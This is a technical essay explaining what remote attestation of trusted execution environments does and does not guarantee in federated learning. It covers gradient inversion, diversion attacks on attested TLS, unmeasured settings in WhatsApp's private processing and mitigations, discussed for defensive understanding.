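# What code attestation does not protect against in federated learning

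## How attestation is used in federated learning, and what it proves

Federated learning lets many parties train one shared machine-learning model without giving their raw data to one another or to whoever runs the training. These parties, called clients, might be millions of phones with the same keyboard app, or a few hospitals or banks that are not allowed to pool their records. A server component called the aggregator combines what the clients contribute. An operator runs the aggregator's machines and starts the software, and the clients ordinarily have to trust the operator's account of what that software does.

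Attestation lets a client check some of what it would otherwise have to trust. Some processors can sign a statement that identifies the code they have loaded. The client sends data only if that code is on a list it accepts. Google and Meta run large systems that work this way, and NVIDIA offers a version for institutions that train models together.

### One round of training, and why updates reveal data

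*Trustworthy AI using Confidential Federated Learning* (Guo, Pietzuch and colleagues) describes a typical round. The aggregator sends the current model to a set of clients. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends back an update, which is the change it would make to the model's parameters. The aggregator combines the updates, usually by some kind of average, and applies the result to the model. The next round starts from the updated model. Training stops when the model meets a criterion that everyone agreed on beforehand, such as a target error.

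The raw data never moves in this scheme, but the update is computed from the data, and an attacker can sometimes work out the data from the update. In the simplest case, a neuron in the first layer computes z = w·x + b from an input x and passes z on only when it is positive. For a single training example, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights w is c times x, and the gradient with respect to b is c, where c is the sensitivity of the loss to that neuron. The update contains both gradients, so an attacker can divide the first by the second to recover x exactly.

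With a batch of examples, the gradients are sums, so the division works only at a neuron that a single example activates. In *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026) get around this limit by subtracting each recovered example's share from the sums. This leaves another neuron with only one example, which they recover and subtract in turn. A server that only observed an honestly trained network could recover 94–100% of the images in ImageNet batches of up to 128. The attack requires a fully connected first layer of this kind and a client that returns the gradient of one batch rather than the net result of several training steps.

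Gradients from language models leak their inputs too. In a transformer, the gradient of an attention layer's weights is a product of matrices, one of which is the layer's input, so the input must lie in a small subspace determined by the gradient. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) searches that subspace for word embeddings, and reconstructed private text from updates to models including Google's Gemma 3 4B. On models that generate text, its word-overlap score stayed above 70% even with modest random noise added to the gradients as a defence.

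So it seems safest to assume that an operator who sees individual updates can see at least some of the data. One defence is for clients to encrypt their updates so that the server can decrypt only the sum. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) says that such protocols are hard to scale and weak against Sybils, which are fake participants that the attacker controls. An operator who supplies every contribution except one can subtract those contributions from the sum to recover the remaining one.

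### What a trusted execution environment adds

The other answer is to use hardware called a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that isolates code and data from the machine's owner and operating system. Intel's SGX isolates a single process, and developers must do considerable work to adapt their programs to it. AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX isolate a whole virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine (CVM). Existing software is easier to move into a CVM, but Guo and colleagues note that a CVM has a larger trusted computing base, which is all the code and hardware that must be correct for a guarantee to hold.

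A TEE on the server hides individual updates from the operator, because only the aggregator's code handles them unencrypted. A TEE on a client mostly protects others from that client. The client's administrators cannot copy the model's weights, and they cannot skip the training or change a preprocessing step without the attestation revealing it. With TEEs on both sides, each side can check the other's attestation.

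Eichner and colleagues point out that suitable TEEs are not widely available on phones, and that the client code has to run inside apps that may be proprietary. Their design therefore attests only the server and relies on published source code for the client.

### Attestation step by step

Powell (2022), in *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation*, sets out the procedure for AMD's processors. Other vendors' versions differ in detail but have the same shape.

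1. The operator's hypervisor, the software that manages virtual machines, loads the initial image into memory page by page. For every page, the processor's security firmware extends a running hash: new digest = Hash(old digest ‖ page ‖ page metadata). The final digest is the measurement. The operator is free to load a different image, but the measurement will then be different.
2. The code starts and generates a fresh key pair inside the TEE. It hashes the public key and asks the firmware for an attestation report with that hash in a 64-byte field called REPORT_DATA. The firmware copies the field into the report without interpreting it.
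3. The firmware signs the report. It derives the signing key from a secret unique to the chip, mixed with the version numbers of the firmware and microcode, and AMD certifies the key through a chain that ends at AMD's own root certificate.
4. The client receives the report and the public key. It checks the signature and the certificates, compares the measurement and the other reported values with its attestation policy, and confirms that the public key hashes to the value in REPORT_DATA.
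5. If everything matches, the client encrypts its data to that public key.

Without the fresh key in step 2, the client would know that an acceptable program is running on a genuine chip somewhere, but would have no way to send data only to that program.

An attestation policy can be very short. Guo and colleagues write theirs as a key-value map, in which each key names a reported claim and each value lists what the client will accept. A policy in that style might look as follows, with invented and shortened values:

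```
{
  "measurement":  ["a41f...", "c09b..."],
  "host_data":    ["77e2..."],
  "firmware_svn": ["23", "24"],
  "debug":        ["off"]
}
```

The two measurements could be the current and previous releases. The firmware's security version numbers exclude chips whose firmware still has known vulnerabilities, and the last line excludes virtual machines that the operator could access with debugging commands. Any claim not in the map can take any value.

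The hardware's measurement is a hash of what is in memory at launch, which for a virtual machine may be little more than the program that boots the operating system. The rest has to be verified some other way. In Google's design, as Eichner and colleagues describe it, a deliberately tiny piece of firmware measures the kernel, and measurement continues up the stack to the application. *AMD SEV-SNP attestation*, Edgeless Systems' documentation for a commercial product, describes a different arrangement, in which the measurement covers the kernel, the initial file system and the boot command line, while a separate field, HOST_DATA, carries the hash of a policy for the containers that run on top.

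An attestation report can also cover the program's settings. *Federated Analytics in Practice* (Srinivas, Cormode and colleagues, 2024) describes Meta's analytics system, which is built on Intel SGX and includes a hash of the public start-up parameters in the report alongside the hash of the program. A phone can then reject a server running the right program with the wrong parameters.

#### Attestation inside the TLS handshake

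In many systems the client and the TEE communicate over TLS, the protocol that secures ordinary web connections, and the attestation can be sent during the handshake that opens the connection. Guo and colleagues do this with standard components. On start-up, each machine generates a temporary TLS key and obtains an attestation report that contains it. The machine then issues itself a certificate for the key, with the report attached as an extension. During the handshake, the other machine checks the report against its attestation policy and drops the connection if the check fails. Model weights and updates are sent only over connections that pass this check.

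A report must be tied to the connection it arrives on, because an attacker could otherwise fetch a genuine report from a real TEE and present it on a connection that ends somewhere else. *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation with Secure Channel* (Mihalcea, Sardar and colleagues, 2026), a draft written for the internet's standards body, lists this binding first among its goals and cites a serious 2026 vulnerability caused by its absence. A companion draft, *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security* (Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues, 2026), proposes a fix within TLS. The TEE signs over a value that both sides derive from the messages of the connection's handshake, so a report from any other connection does not match. Either side can attest, or both. The design is unfinished, and its security still needs formal validation.

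Mihalcea and colleagues stress that even a report bound to a connection shows only the machine's state at the moment of collection, while the connection may stay open long afterwards. A client can shorten this gap by requesting new reports at intervals, but the machine's state can still change between them.

### Differential privacy, the property the code should have

Attestation identifies code. Whether the code protects anybody is a separate matter, and keeping updates away from the operator is not enough, because the operator normally receives the finished model and a model can retain details of individual training examples. The usual standard for what may leave the TEE is differential privacy (DP). A randomised algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and for every set S of possible outputs,

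Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Under differential privacy with ε = 1 and a negligible δ, one person's participation can make any outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely. A training program achieves this by capping the size of each contribution and adding random noise in proportion to the cap. This limit applies whatever the other people's data looks like, so it holds even if all the other participants in a round are Sybils (fake clients controlled by an attacker), provided the server adds the noise after the contributions are capped.

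Zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP) expresses the loss in one number, ρ. It requires that, for every such pair D and D′ and every order α > 1, the Rényi divergence between the two output distributions is at most ρα. This divergence measures how easily one can tell the distributions apart. When an algorithm uses the same data for a second release, the ρ values of the two releases add.

### Google's system for Gboard

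*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines these parts. Google uses it to train language models for Gboard, the Android keyboard, under tighter privacy budgets than its earlier system allowed.

In this design, unlike the textbook round, phones upload their training data in encrypted form, and all the training happens later in TEEs on Google's servers. For a Japanese language model, phones sent 17.8 million uploads over about six days before training began. Training then ran for 3,000 rounds, with 6,500 contributions in each. A phone therefore cannot check the attestation of the machine that will train on its data, because that machine is not yet running when the phone uploads.

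A key management service, itself a cluster of TEEs, solves the problem by acting as an intermediary. It generates the encryption keys and keeps the decryption keys in its protected memory. The phone verifies the attestation of this one service and receives an access policy, a document that names the programs allowed to decrypt the upload and limits how they may use it. The phone then encrypts its data with the service's public key and cryptographically binds the policy to the ciphertext, so that nobody can later substitute a laxer one. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes the same key service in an analytics system and gives two reasons for this design. The phone downloads one attestation instead of a chain of them, and the server jobs can start after the upload.

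When the operator starts training, a root TEE presents its attestation report to the key service. The service compares the report with the data's access policy and releases the decryption keys only if the report satisfies the policy. The root runs the training program and assigns parts of the work to worker TEEs after checking their measurements over an encrypted channel. The operator's software moves the ciphertext and can track which uploads go into each round, but cannot read them. The only unencrypted data it receives is what the program is designed to release. The key service records each of these releases, partly to prevent an interrupted run from resuming from an arbitrary earlier point.

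The example access policy in Daly and colleagues' paper lists accepted values at four levels, once for the root and once for the workers. The levels are the firmware (with minimum security versions for the AMD chip), the kernel (with a pattern that the boot command line must match), the base operating system image, and the application container. The policy also contains the full text of the only Python program the root will run. Near the top, the program sets `_MAX_ZCDP = 0.58`. It later computes the zCDP of the planned training and stops with an error if the result exceeds that limit. By the standard conversion ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)), a ρ of 0.58 corresponds to an ε of about 6.2 at δ = 10⁻⁶.

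The 0.58 cap is a constant in the program, and the hardware does not enforce it. Attestation establishes that this program is the one that runs, but the cap is only as reliable as the code that computes the value compared with it.

Google's key service also gives its keys an expiry date and erases them afterwards, which makes any remaining uploads unreadable. The time limit is enforced on a best-effort basis because a TEE has no easy access to a trusted clock, and Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders cannot verify it.

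#### Transparency logs and reproducible builds

A phone can compare hashes, but people have to judge whether the programs behind them are any good, and they need to know which programs to read. The system relies on a transparency log for this, a public record from which nobody can remove an entry unnoticed. Google publishes the signed hashes of the key service's software and of every access policy in a log called Rekor, which Eichner and colleagues say is run by an independent non-profit. The log's operator issues a signed inclusion proof for each entry, and a phone uploads only if it gets valid proofs for both the key service and the policy.

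The log guards against an operator who shows auditors one policy and serves another to selected phones. A phone accepts only policies that are in the log, so anyone who watches the log can list every policy a phone could accept, without needing access to any phone.

Reproducible builds link the hash to the source code. If the same source always compiles to the same bytes, an auditor can build the published code, hash the result and compare it with the log. The training program does not need this step because the policy contains its text, so publishing the policy also publishes the program.

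All of this lets people inspect the code, but it doesn't show that anyone has. Eichner and colleagues acknowledge that the privacy guarantee may be inadequate if whoever writes an access policy is malicious or makes a mistake, though their system lets users and auditors find out. The design lets a client require that an independent auditor also sign each policy before the client uploads anything, but Google's production system did not use this option as of the paper's March 2025 revision. *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024), an earlier paper from the same group at Google, asks for access policies that enforce complicated DP algorithms across many machines and are still simple enough to convince an outside researcher, though these goals conflict.

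### Training across institutions

Hospitals and banks can use a simpler setup, because there are few of them and they stay online. Each one can verify the aggregator's attestation directly on every connection, and the aggregator can verify theirs. Guo and colleagues built such a prototype on NVIDIA's federated learning software, running every participant in a TEE and connecting them through the attested TLS handshake. In a first test on a small image-classification task, throughput fell by about five percent.

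The motives for using attestation also differ. NVIDIA's *FLARE Confidential Federated AI*, the documentation for a feature still in technical preview, gives as much space to model theft as to data leakage. A company that sends a valuable model to a partner's servers wants proof that the partner's administrators cannot copy it, so it withholds the model until the partner's machine has attested.

Mutual attestation becomes circular if every machine's measured state includes its own policy. The aggregator's policy contains the clients' measurements, and the clients' policies contain the aggregator's, so neither side can compute its hash before the other. Guo and colleagues avoid this by including the aggregator's policy in what it attests and leaving the clients' policies out. The clients can still check who the aggregator will admit before they trust it with anything.

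### The guarantee as a conditional

Taken literally, a valid attestation report establishes rather little. It shows that a genuine chip with certain firmware loaded an image with a certain hash, and that the code in the image supplied a certain public key. Everything a client actually cares about needs further premises, which one can write as a conditional:

> If the hardware holds, and the measured code has property P for every input and every way of running it, then P holds.

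In Gboard's case, P would be something like "nothing leaves the TEEs except results within the stated zCDP limit". The hardware premise holds only if the chip keeps the TEE's memory secret and unaltered and nobody can forge its signature. Google's researchers state this premise. Eichner and colleagues exclude physical attacks, side channels (information that leaks through how a program runs, such as its timing) and processor flaws from their threat model. Lagzdin and Ramage (2025), in *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, make their claim "subject to known weaknesses in current-generation TEEs". Google has since begun to hedge against this premise failing. Gascón and Raykova (2026), in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, describe a newer analytics service in which individual contributions stay encrypted even inside the TEE, so breaking the TEE alone does not expose them.

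The requirement covers "every input and every way of running it" because the operator controls much that the measurement does not fix. The operator chooses which uploads go into a run and can start the program, stop it, or start it twice. In an example from Eichner and colleagues, a program adds up the values of a required number of users and releases the sum. The operator feeds it one real user's value and simulates all the other users with the value zero, so the sum is the real user's value. The operator can also run an analysis once with the target's data and once without, then subtract the results. In both cases the measurement is correct, the attestation check passes, and the code runs as written, but the property "reveals only aggregates" was never true of that code for every input. An (ε, δ) bound can meet the requirement because its definition covers all datasets, but only if the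 program implements it correctly and something limits how often the program runs.

Each later section examines one way in which a condition of this guarantee fails.

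## Components that share the same measurement

A client can use a matching measurement to confirm which program it has reached, but a hospital usually wants to know whether it has reached its own consortium's aggregator. A matching measurement doesn't establish this, because anyone with a copy of the program and a suitable processor can start it and get the same measurement. Components that do different jobs also often share a measurement.

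### Where identical measurements come from

Developers sometimes make the measurements match deliberately, by building one image that contains both the client's code and the aggregator's and selecting the role with a start-up parameter. *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* (Imamura, 2026) lists this as one of five existing ways to let a group of machines attest to one another. Each machine reads the measurement in its own attestation report and checks that every other machine's report contains the same value, so nobody has to distribute a list of expected measurements.

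Confidential virtual machines that run different software can also share a measurement, because the measurement covers so little of that software. On AMD SEV-SNP, the launch measurement by default covers only the OVMF firmware, which finds and starts the boot loader. NVFlare's *IP Protection Security Architecture with FLARE and Confidential Computing*, a design document for NVIDIA's federated learning software, lists the kernel, the initial file system and the kernel's command line as missing from the default measurement. The launch option `kernel-hashes=on` adds all three, but the measurement still doesn't cover the application on the disk.

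Other processors measure different components. IBM's s390 mainframes measure the kernel, initial file system and command line, while Intel TDX measures the firmware and provides four registers that software can extend as it loads more code. *Unifying Confidential Attestation* (Feldman-Fitzthum and Murik, 2022) compared these schemes and noted that most TEEs do not measure the whole stack.

NVIDIA's design protects the application by encrypting the disk. A small program in the measured initial file system sends an attestation report to a remote service, which releases the disk key if the measurement equals a stored value. The measurement therefore identifies the boot software, while whoever built and encrypted the disk determines what runs afterwards. A server and a client with the same boot software and command line would report the same value even if their disks held different programs.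 The example launch command in the NVFlare document adds a `vm_id` argument to that command line, so with `kernel-hashes=on`, machines with different IDs have different measurements.

The large cloud providers differ in what they let customers verify. AWS's *Attest an Amazon EC2 instance with AMD SEV-SNP* defines the launch measurement as a hash of the initial memory contents and processor state, which customers can use to validate the initial boot code. On AWS that code is the firmware, which runs before anything in the customer's machine image, according to AWS's *AMD SEV-SNP for Amazon EC2 instances*. Customers running unrelated software can therefore have the same measurement.

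In *Secure Lifecycle Management of Confidential Virtual Machines in Public Clouds*, Sereno, Castro and colleagues examined three cloud providers with federated learning in mind and concluded that customers still have to trust each of them. AWS publishes its firmware's source code, but the firmware doesn't reliably measure what boots after it. Google discloses only its firmware's binary, and customers can't reliably detect whether someone has maliciously replaced the later boot components. Azure doesn't let customers check that a report from AMD's security processor is fresh, which in the researchers' assessment prevents customers from verifying any of the software.

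Generic container hosts can also share a measurement. A container is a packaged application, and a cloud provider can run anybody's containers on one standard virtual machine image. Confidential Containers is an open-source project for running containers in TEEs. Its documentation, *Features*, describes a deliberate choice to let workloads with different container images look identical in attestation by default. If the workloads can also request attestation reports, two of them "could produce interchangeable attestation reports" even when different parties operate them. The developers call the resulting attack an evidence factory.

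### A worked example

Suppose three hospitals, A, B and C, train a model with one aggregator. All four machines boot the same image, whose measurement is M. The image reads its role and the minimum number of clients per round from start-up parameters that the measurement does not cover. Every party's policy accepts only M. The consortium starts its aggregator with a minimum of three clients per round.

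An outsider downloads the image, which the consortium has published for auditors, and rents a machine with a suitable processor. The outsider starts the image as an aggregator with a minimum of one and diverts hospital A's connection to this machine, for example by tampering with the lookup of the aggregator's network address. Hospital A sends a nonce, a random number chosen for this connection, and examines the report it receives.

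| Property | Consortium's aggregator | Outsider's copy | Does A check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | genuine AMD chip | genuine AMD chip | yes |
| Measurement | M | M | yes |
| Firmware version | current | current | yes |
| Debugging | off | off | yes |
| Public key | matches the report | matches the report | yes |
| A's nonce | present | present | yes |
| Role | aggregator | aggregator | no |
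| Minimum number of clients | 3 | 1 | no |
| Who started it | the consortium | the outsider | no |

Every check that A makes succeeds. So A receives a starting model w, trains it on its patients' data and sends back its update u_A. The aggregator's code waits for the minimum number of updates, averages them and releases the new model:

w′ = w + (u₁ + … + uₙ)/n

For the outsider, n is 1, so w′ = w + u_A, and subtracting w from w′ gives A's update exactly. If a parameter is 0.500 in the starting model and 0.512 in the released one, A's update to it was 0.012. The outsider can then use the gradient attacks described earlier to try to reconstruct patient records from the update. If the starting model is also a start-up input, the outsider can choose one that makes those attacks easier.

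Nobody changed a byte of the code. An average over one hospital is that hospital's update.

The outsider can get around a minimum of three clients built into the code, because M is also the measurement of a valid client. It starts two more copies of the image as clients, gives them data whose updates u₁ and u₂ it can compute, and calculates A's update as u_A = 3(w′ − w) − u₁ − u₂. Differential privacy would still limit what the outsider learns about A's data, provided the code always adds the noise and no start-up parameter can reduce it.

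### One image per role, and the circular dependency

One fix is to build a separate image for each role. The hospitals then accept only the aggregator's measurement, and the aggregator accepts only the clients'. Each image is also smaller than a shared one, which has to include the code and dependencies of every role.

In the example, this step alone doesn't stop the outsider, who boots the aggregator image. The step does help if the developers also build the minimum of three into that image, because an aggregator with a minimum of one then has a different measurement. Even then, the outsider can still run the approved aggregator and two approved clients.

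Separate images also run into the circular dependency of mutual attestation if each one has to contain the other's measurement. Write C_agg and C_cl for the two programs without their lists of accepted peers, and H for the hash. The measurements would have to satisfy

M_agg = H(C_agg ‖ M_cl) and M_cl = H(C_cl ‖ M_agg).

Filling in a provisional value for M_cl changes M_agg, which changes M_cl again, and so on without end. If the hash function is secure, searching for a consistent pair of values is infeasible. Using the same image for both components avoids this problem, which is one reason to accept shared measurements.

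With the solution of Guo and colleagues, which leaves the clients' policies out of what the clients attest, the developers can work in a fixed order:

1. They build the client and compute its measurement.
2. They write that measurement into the aggregator's policy, include the policy in what the aggregator attests, and compute the aggregator's values.
3. They write the aggregator's values into the clients' policies, which no attestation covers.

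The aggregator then cannot tell which servers a client will connect to. If a client's administrators loosen its policy, they first put at risk that client's own data, which they already hold. But if clients send back whole models rather than just the changes, the administrators could connect the client to their own server and collect the model, which the client's TEE was supposed to keep from them.

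Other designs keep both lists under attestation. *MAGE* (Chen and Zhang, 2020) relies on Intel SGX hashing a program's memory pages in the order they load, which allows a hash to stop partway and resume. Every program in the group loads its own code first and a shared table last. For each program, the table records the state of the hash just before the table loads. To derive a peer's measurement, a program takes the peer's entry and continues the hash over its own copy of the table. The entries depend only on the programs' code, so creating the table doesn't require knowing any program's final measurement. *Cerisier* (2026), a framework for proving properties of programs that use attestation, includes a formal model of this protocol.

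Imamura's method works on source code and doesn't depend on how a particular processor computes its hash. Every program carries the source of the whole group as data, rebuilds its peer from that source and measures the result. In a test with two trivial programs on AWS's Nitro Enclaves, this took about seven seconds, and larger programs would take longer. The method lets each program inspect which peers the others accept, but every member must share its source code with the others. With *MAGE*, a company can join by contributing only a hash state and a size. In their basic forms, both methods require the developers to rebuild the whole group when one member changes.

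Components can also fetch the accepted measurements at run time from a service or from lists that auditors have signed. This removes the circularity, but whoever signs the lists can then approve any code.

### The role in a signed field

A consortium that wants to keep one image can put the role somewhere else in the attestation report. AMD's reports have the HOST_DATA field for this, and Intel TDX has a similar one called MR_CONFIG_ID. The host fills the field at launch and cannot change it afterwards, and the processor signs it together with the measurement. The hospitals' policy would then have two entries:

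```
{
  "measurement": ["M"],
  "host_data":   ["hash of: role=aggregator, min_clients=3"]
}
```

This check catches an outsider who starts the image with a minimum of one only if HOST_DATA contains the hash of those settings. The outsider controls the host, which supplies the field, and can write the hash of the approved settings there instead. The processor signs the field without checking it against the settings, so the program itself has to hash the settings it receives, compare the result with HOST_DATA and stop if they differ.

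The program can instead write its role into REPORT_DATA, a field it controls, but the verifier can then rely on that role only if the program reports it truthfully. Imamura gives the general condition: the verifier must know from the source code that the program never changes its role after start-up, behaves according to that role, and reports it faithfully. Without that knowledge, the signed report shows only that the machine runs M and what role the program reported.

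These fields can also break the circular dependency. In an SGX design that Imamura describes, the first program's code contains the second program's measurement, and the second receives the first's measurement through a configuration field at launch. The report includes this field but the measurement does not, so filling it in doesn't change the second program's measurement.

Google Cloud's Confidential Space, which runs a container in a confidential virtual machine, has a more readable version. According to Google Cloud's *Attestation token claims*, Google's attestation service issues a signed token that lists the container's hash, its full command line and any environment variables that the person starting it has overridden. A data owner can write conditions on these values. For example, the condition `size(assertion.submods.container.cmd_override) == 0`, from Google Cloud's *Attestation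 assertions*, rejects any container whose default command somebody has replaced. If a data owner checks only the container's hash, the same container can still pass in different roles when an argument or environment variable selects the role.

### Container execution policies

After the check has passed, the operator of a generic container host can still change what runs. In *Confidential Container Groups*, Johnson, Volos and colleagues describe this problem in the system they built for Azure. Software outside the TEE downloads the container images and controls which ones an agent inside the virtual machine mounts and starts, and with which commands. An ordinary attestation report covers the operating system, this agent and the container software, but not the containers the host starts later.

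A malicious host can start exactly the containers that a verifier expects, wait until they have obtained a decryption key, and then load another container into the same virtual machine to gain access. Requesting a new report with extra data from the program doesn't prevent this, because the host adds the malicious container after the verifier has read the report.

Their remedy is an execution policy, which lists every action the agent may take. It identifies the layers of each container image by hash and fixes their stacking order, the environment variables and the start command. The host puts the hash of this policy into HOST_DATA, and the agent refuses any action that the policy does not allow. The signed report then covers the starting state and every change the host can make to it. NVIDIA's documentation for confidential containers also requires a complete attestation to cover the operations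 that an untrusted host may request inside the virtual machine.

The sample token in Microsoft's *Attestation in Confidential containers on Azure Container Instances* contains the launch measurement of Microsoft's standard virtual machine, a statement that this machine is compliant and, in a separate host-data field, the hash of the customer's policy. A hospital that checks only the first two confirms that Microsoft's generic container host is running. This is true for every customer of the service, so the hospital also has to check the policy hash.

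If the policy leaves the environment variables or the start command open, and one of them selects the role, the host can choose the role again. Even a strict policy doesn't identify who starts the containers. The outsider in the example can copy the consortium's policy word for word, run it on a rented machine and produce a report that matches in every field the hospitals check.

### Diverted connections

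The example assumes that the outsider can connect A to the wrong machine. In ordinary TLS, certificates prevent this. A certificate authority signs the server's name together with its long-term public key, and the client rejects a server that cannot prove it holds the key for the expected name.

Some attested versions of TLS drop this protection. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, formally analysed two of them, Intel's RA-TLS and a draft for the internet's standards body, the IETF. Both protocols send attestation evidence in place of the certificate. Sardar (2025), in *Identity Crisis in Attested TLS for Confidential Computing*, sets the two signed statements side by side:

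- A certificate is sign(certificate authority; name ‖ long-term key).
- Attestation evidence is sign(processor; measurement ‖ temporary key).

When the attestation evidence does not name the server, the client knows what software it has reached but not whose machine the software is running on. An attacker can then redirect the connection to any server that runs the same software in a TEE. The attack does not require a hardware flaw, but a flaw makes it worse, because an attacker who has extracted the attestation key of a single chip can sign whatever measurement the client expects. The IETF draft *RATS Security Considerations* (2026) calls this stronger version a "diversion attack".

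The handshake in Guo and colleagues' prototype has the same gap, because each machine issues its own certificate and no outside authority confirms the name in it. The prototype is built on NVIDIA's federated learning software, which has its own authentication layer, and would depend on that layer to detect a diverted connection.

The hardware's report also does not establish where a machine is. Sardar points out that in a public cloud, the provider is the only source of this information, so a hospital that must keep its data in one country cannot use the report to confirm that it is doing so.

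Adding the server's name back doesn't rule out relay attacks, in which the client accepts another machine's evidence. In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) started from a protocol they had already repaired against diversion. They used an automated protocol checker to examine seven ways of tying the evidence to the TLS handshake and found all seven insecure. Their model lets the attacker learn the server's temporary TLS key, which is a strong assumption, but they point out that poor random numbers inside the virtual machine could expose the key.

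In September 2026, the company Privasys responded to the finding by moving its implementations to attestation after the handshake. The IETF draft in which the diversion problem first came up had been withdrawn in July. As of September, Sardar and colleagues still considered the implementations by Edgeless Systems and Meta vulnerable. Their conclusion also weighs against the approach of Sheffer and colleagues, described earlier, which puts the binding inside the handshake.

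They recommend attesting after the handshake. In the version that Sardar presented in 2025, the client and server first complete a normal TLS handshake with the server's ordinary certificate. The client then requests evidence, and the server returns a report tied to secret key material from that same connection and signed with the certified key. This gives the client both the server's name and its measurement. Sardar was still working on the formal model of this design at the time.

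### Owner certificates, instance keys and nonces

In the example, a certificate for the consortium's aggregator would stop the outsider, who has the image but not the private key. But it is difficult to get that key into the right TEE. If the owner builds it into the published image, everybody has it. If a key service releases it to any machine with the measurement M, the outsider's copy also qualifies. The key release policy in the NVFlare document compares only the measurement, so a second machine that boots the same image with the same command line would also pass.

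It is safer for the instance to generate its own key inside the TEE and for the owner to then certify that key. Guo and colleagues' sample policy has an entry for REPORT_DATA. If a client puts the hash of one instance's public key there, it accepts only that instance, even if other copies of the program exist. The key is lost when the instance stops, so every restart requires a new certificate or a new policy. This is manageable with three hospitals and one aggregator, but it would be a lot of work for a service that starts and stops hundreds of workers.

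Cloud providers can vouch for an instance themselves. Google Cloud's tokens contain the virtual machine's project, zone and ID, and a hospital that checks the project would reject the outsider's copy. The hospital has to trust Google for these fields, because AMD's and Intel's hardware has no information about Google's projects. On AWS, a dedicated host signs its reports with a key unique to its chip. A shared machine uses a key that AMD issued to AWS, so its reports identify the provider but not the chip.

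All of this works only if every participant has to attest. In NVIDIA's software, the server and clients exchange attestation tokens when a client registers and again at intervals, and the system shuts down if a site with confidential computing fails the check. But according to NVFlare's *Confidential Computing*, the system skips sites without confidential computing enabled. In a mixed group, a hospital can therefore find that every token it checked was valid and still be training alongside machines that never produced one.

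Nonces help the least here. A nonce proves that a report is new, because the machine must have produced it after the client chose the nonce. But the outsider's copy is also running, so it can include A's nonce in a new report as easily as the real aggregator can.

Even with certified instance keys, an operator that also issues the certificates can start a second aggregator from the approved image, certify its key and send one hospital there. Both aggregators then have the right measurement and a valid certificate. The hospitals can prevent this by certifying the key themselves. Every hospital must sign the same instance key and refuse to sign another for the same training job while the first is in use.

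## Settings and training data that the measurement does not cover

Suppose the three hospitals have certified one aggregator's key, so they know that the machine is theirs and that it runs the program they reviewed. The program still reads inputs after the processor has measured it, including configuration files, hardware descriptions, a starting model and the training records. Whoever supplies these inputs can change the result without changing the measurement.

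### Environment variables and boot tables

Some of the best public evidence on unmeasured settings comes from WhatsApp's message summaries, a service that doesn't train models but uses many of the parts that a federated aggregator would. A language model writes the summaries inside TEEs, using AMD SEV-SNP virtual machines and NVIDIA's confidential GPUs, and clients check an attestation report before they send anything. Meta commissioned outside reviews before the launch. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists the 28 issues that the security company found in twelve weeks. The reviewers rated eight of them high severity, and two of those eight involved inputs that the measurement did not cover.

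In WhatsApp's Private Inference, the measurement did not cover a set of environment variables, which are named values that a program reads when it starts. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that the virtual machines loaded these variables from files after the processor had taken the measurement. On Linux, one such variable makes the system load an extra library into a program. A malicious insider at Meta could have used it to run their own code inside the TEE and log every message, and the attestation report would still have been valid.

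Meta now allows only letters, digits and a few symbols in these variables, and its software rejects variables known to be dangerous. These checks stop a variable from bringing in code, but they would help less in a training system, where an ordinary number can do damage. For example, a noise multiplier of 0 would pass the character check and turn off differential privacy.

The other unmeasured input was the ACPI tables, which describe the hardware to the operating system. In a virtual machine, the hypervisor can supply these tables. According to Trail of Bits, false tables could have described fake devices with access to protected memory, which would have exposed messages and encryption keys.

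This problem isn't limited to WhatsApp. ACPI tables can contain bytecode programs that the guest's kernel executes. In *BadAML*, Takekoshi, Mori and colleagues (2025) used this to run arbitrary code inside confidential virtual machines without affecting attestation. The attack worked on both Linux and Windows, and it doesn't depend on a particular make of processor. *Reproducing and mitigating BadAML* (Meyer, July 2026) reports that the attack also worked from end to end against Contrast, a product for running containers in TEEs, until Contrast's developers added a defence.

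A defence can either measure the tables or sandbox the bytecode. Meta wrote its own boot loader, which verifies the tables, so tampering with them now changes the measurement. Takekoshi and colleagues leave the tables unmeasured and confine the bytecode to a sandbox, which they evaluated on 18 types of cloud machine. Contrast's sandbox lets the bytecode access only the memory pages that the virtual machine already shares with its host. Measuring the tables seems the stronger choice where the operator can keep them identical on every machine. A sandbox suits a cloud provider whose tables vary, but the sandbox itself has to be correct.

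Checking a measured value also requires knowing what it should be. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) describes a security company's tests of Google Cloud machines that combined Intel TDX with NVIDIA H100 GPUs. The testers could predict one of Intel's four extendable registers exactly. They did not precompute another, which they considered harder to reproduce because its contents vary with events at run time. A third stayed at zero because nothing in their boot sequence wrote to it, so it contained no information about the application or its settings. The testers also had to switch the GPU to a "ready" state after every reboot, and the attestation report did not reflect that state.

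Verifying a machine may not cover the devices attached to it. The WhatsApp service did not at first verify the attestation of the GPUs that ran its language models, an omission that Trail of Bits also rated high severity. heise online's *Writing Help*, a news article on the reviews, reports that the security firm NCC Group found that the protected machines had unnecessary network interfaces, through which a compromised host could have extracted data.

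Trail of Bits found 28 issues. Meta fully resolved 16 before launch, partly addressed four more, and deliberately left eight minor ones unfixed. The reviewers generally advise developers to measure every input or treat it as hostile. They think developers could have caught many of the problems by testing the service with misbehaving components and malicious inputs. Tests of normal operation wouldn't have revealed them, because the service worked correctly with honest inputs.

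### Parameters and weights loaded at run time

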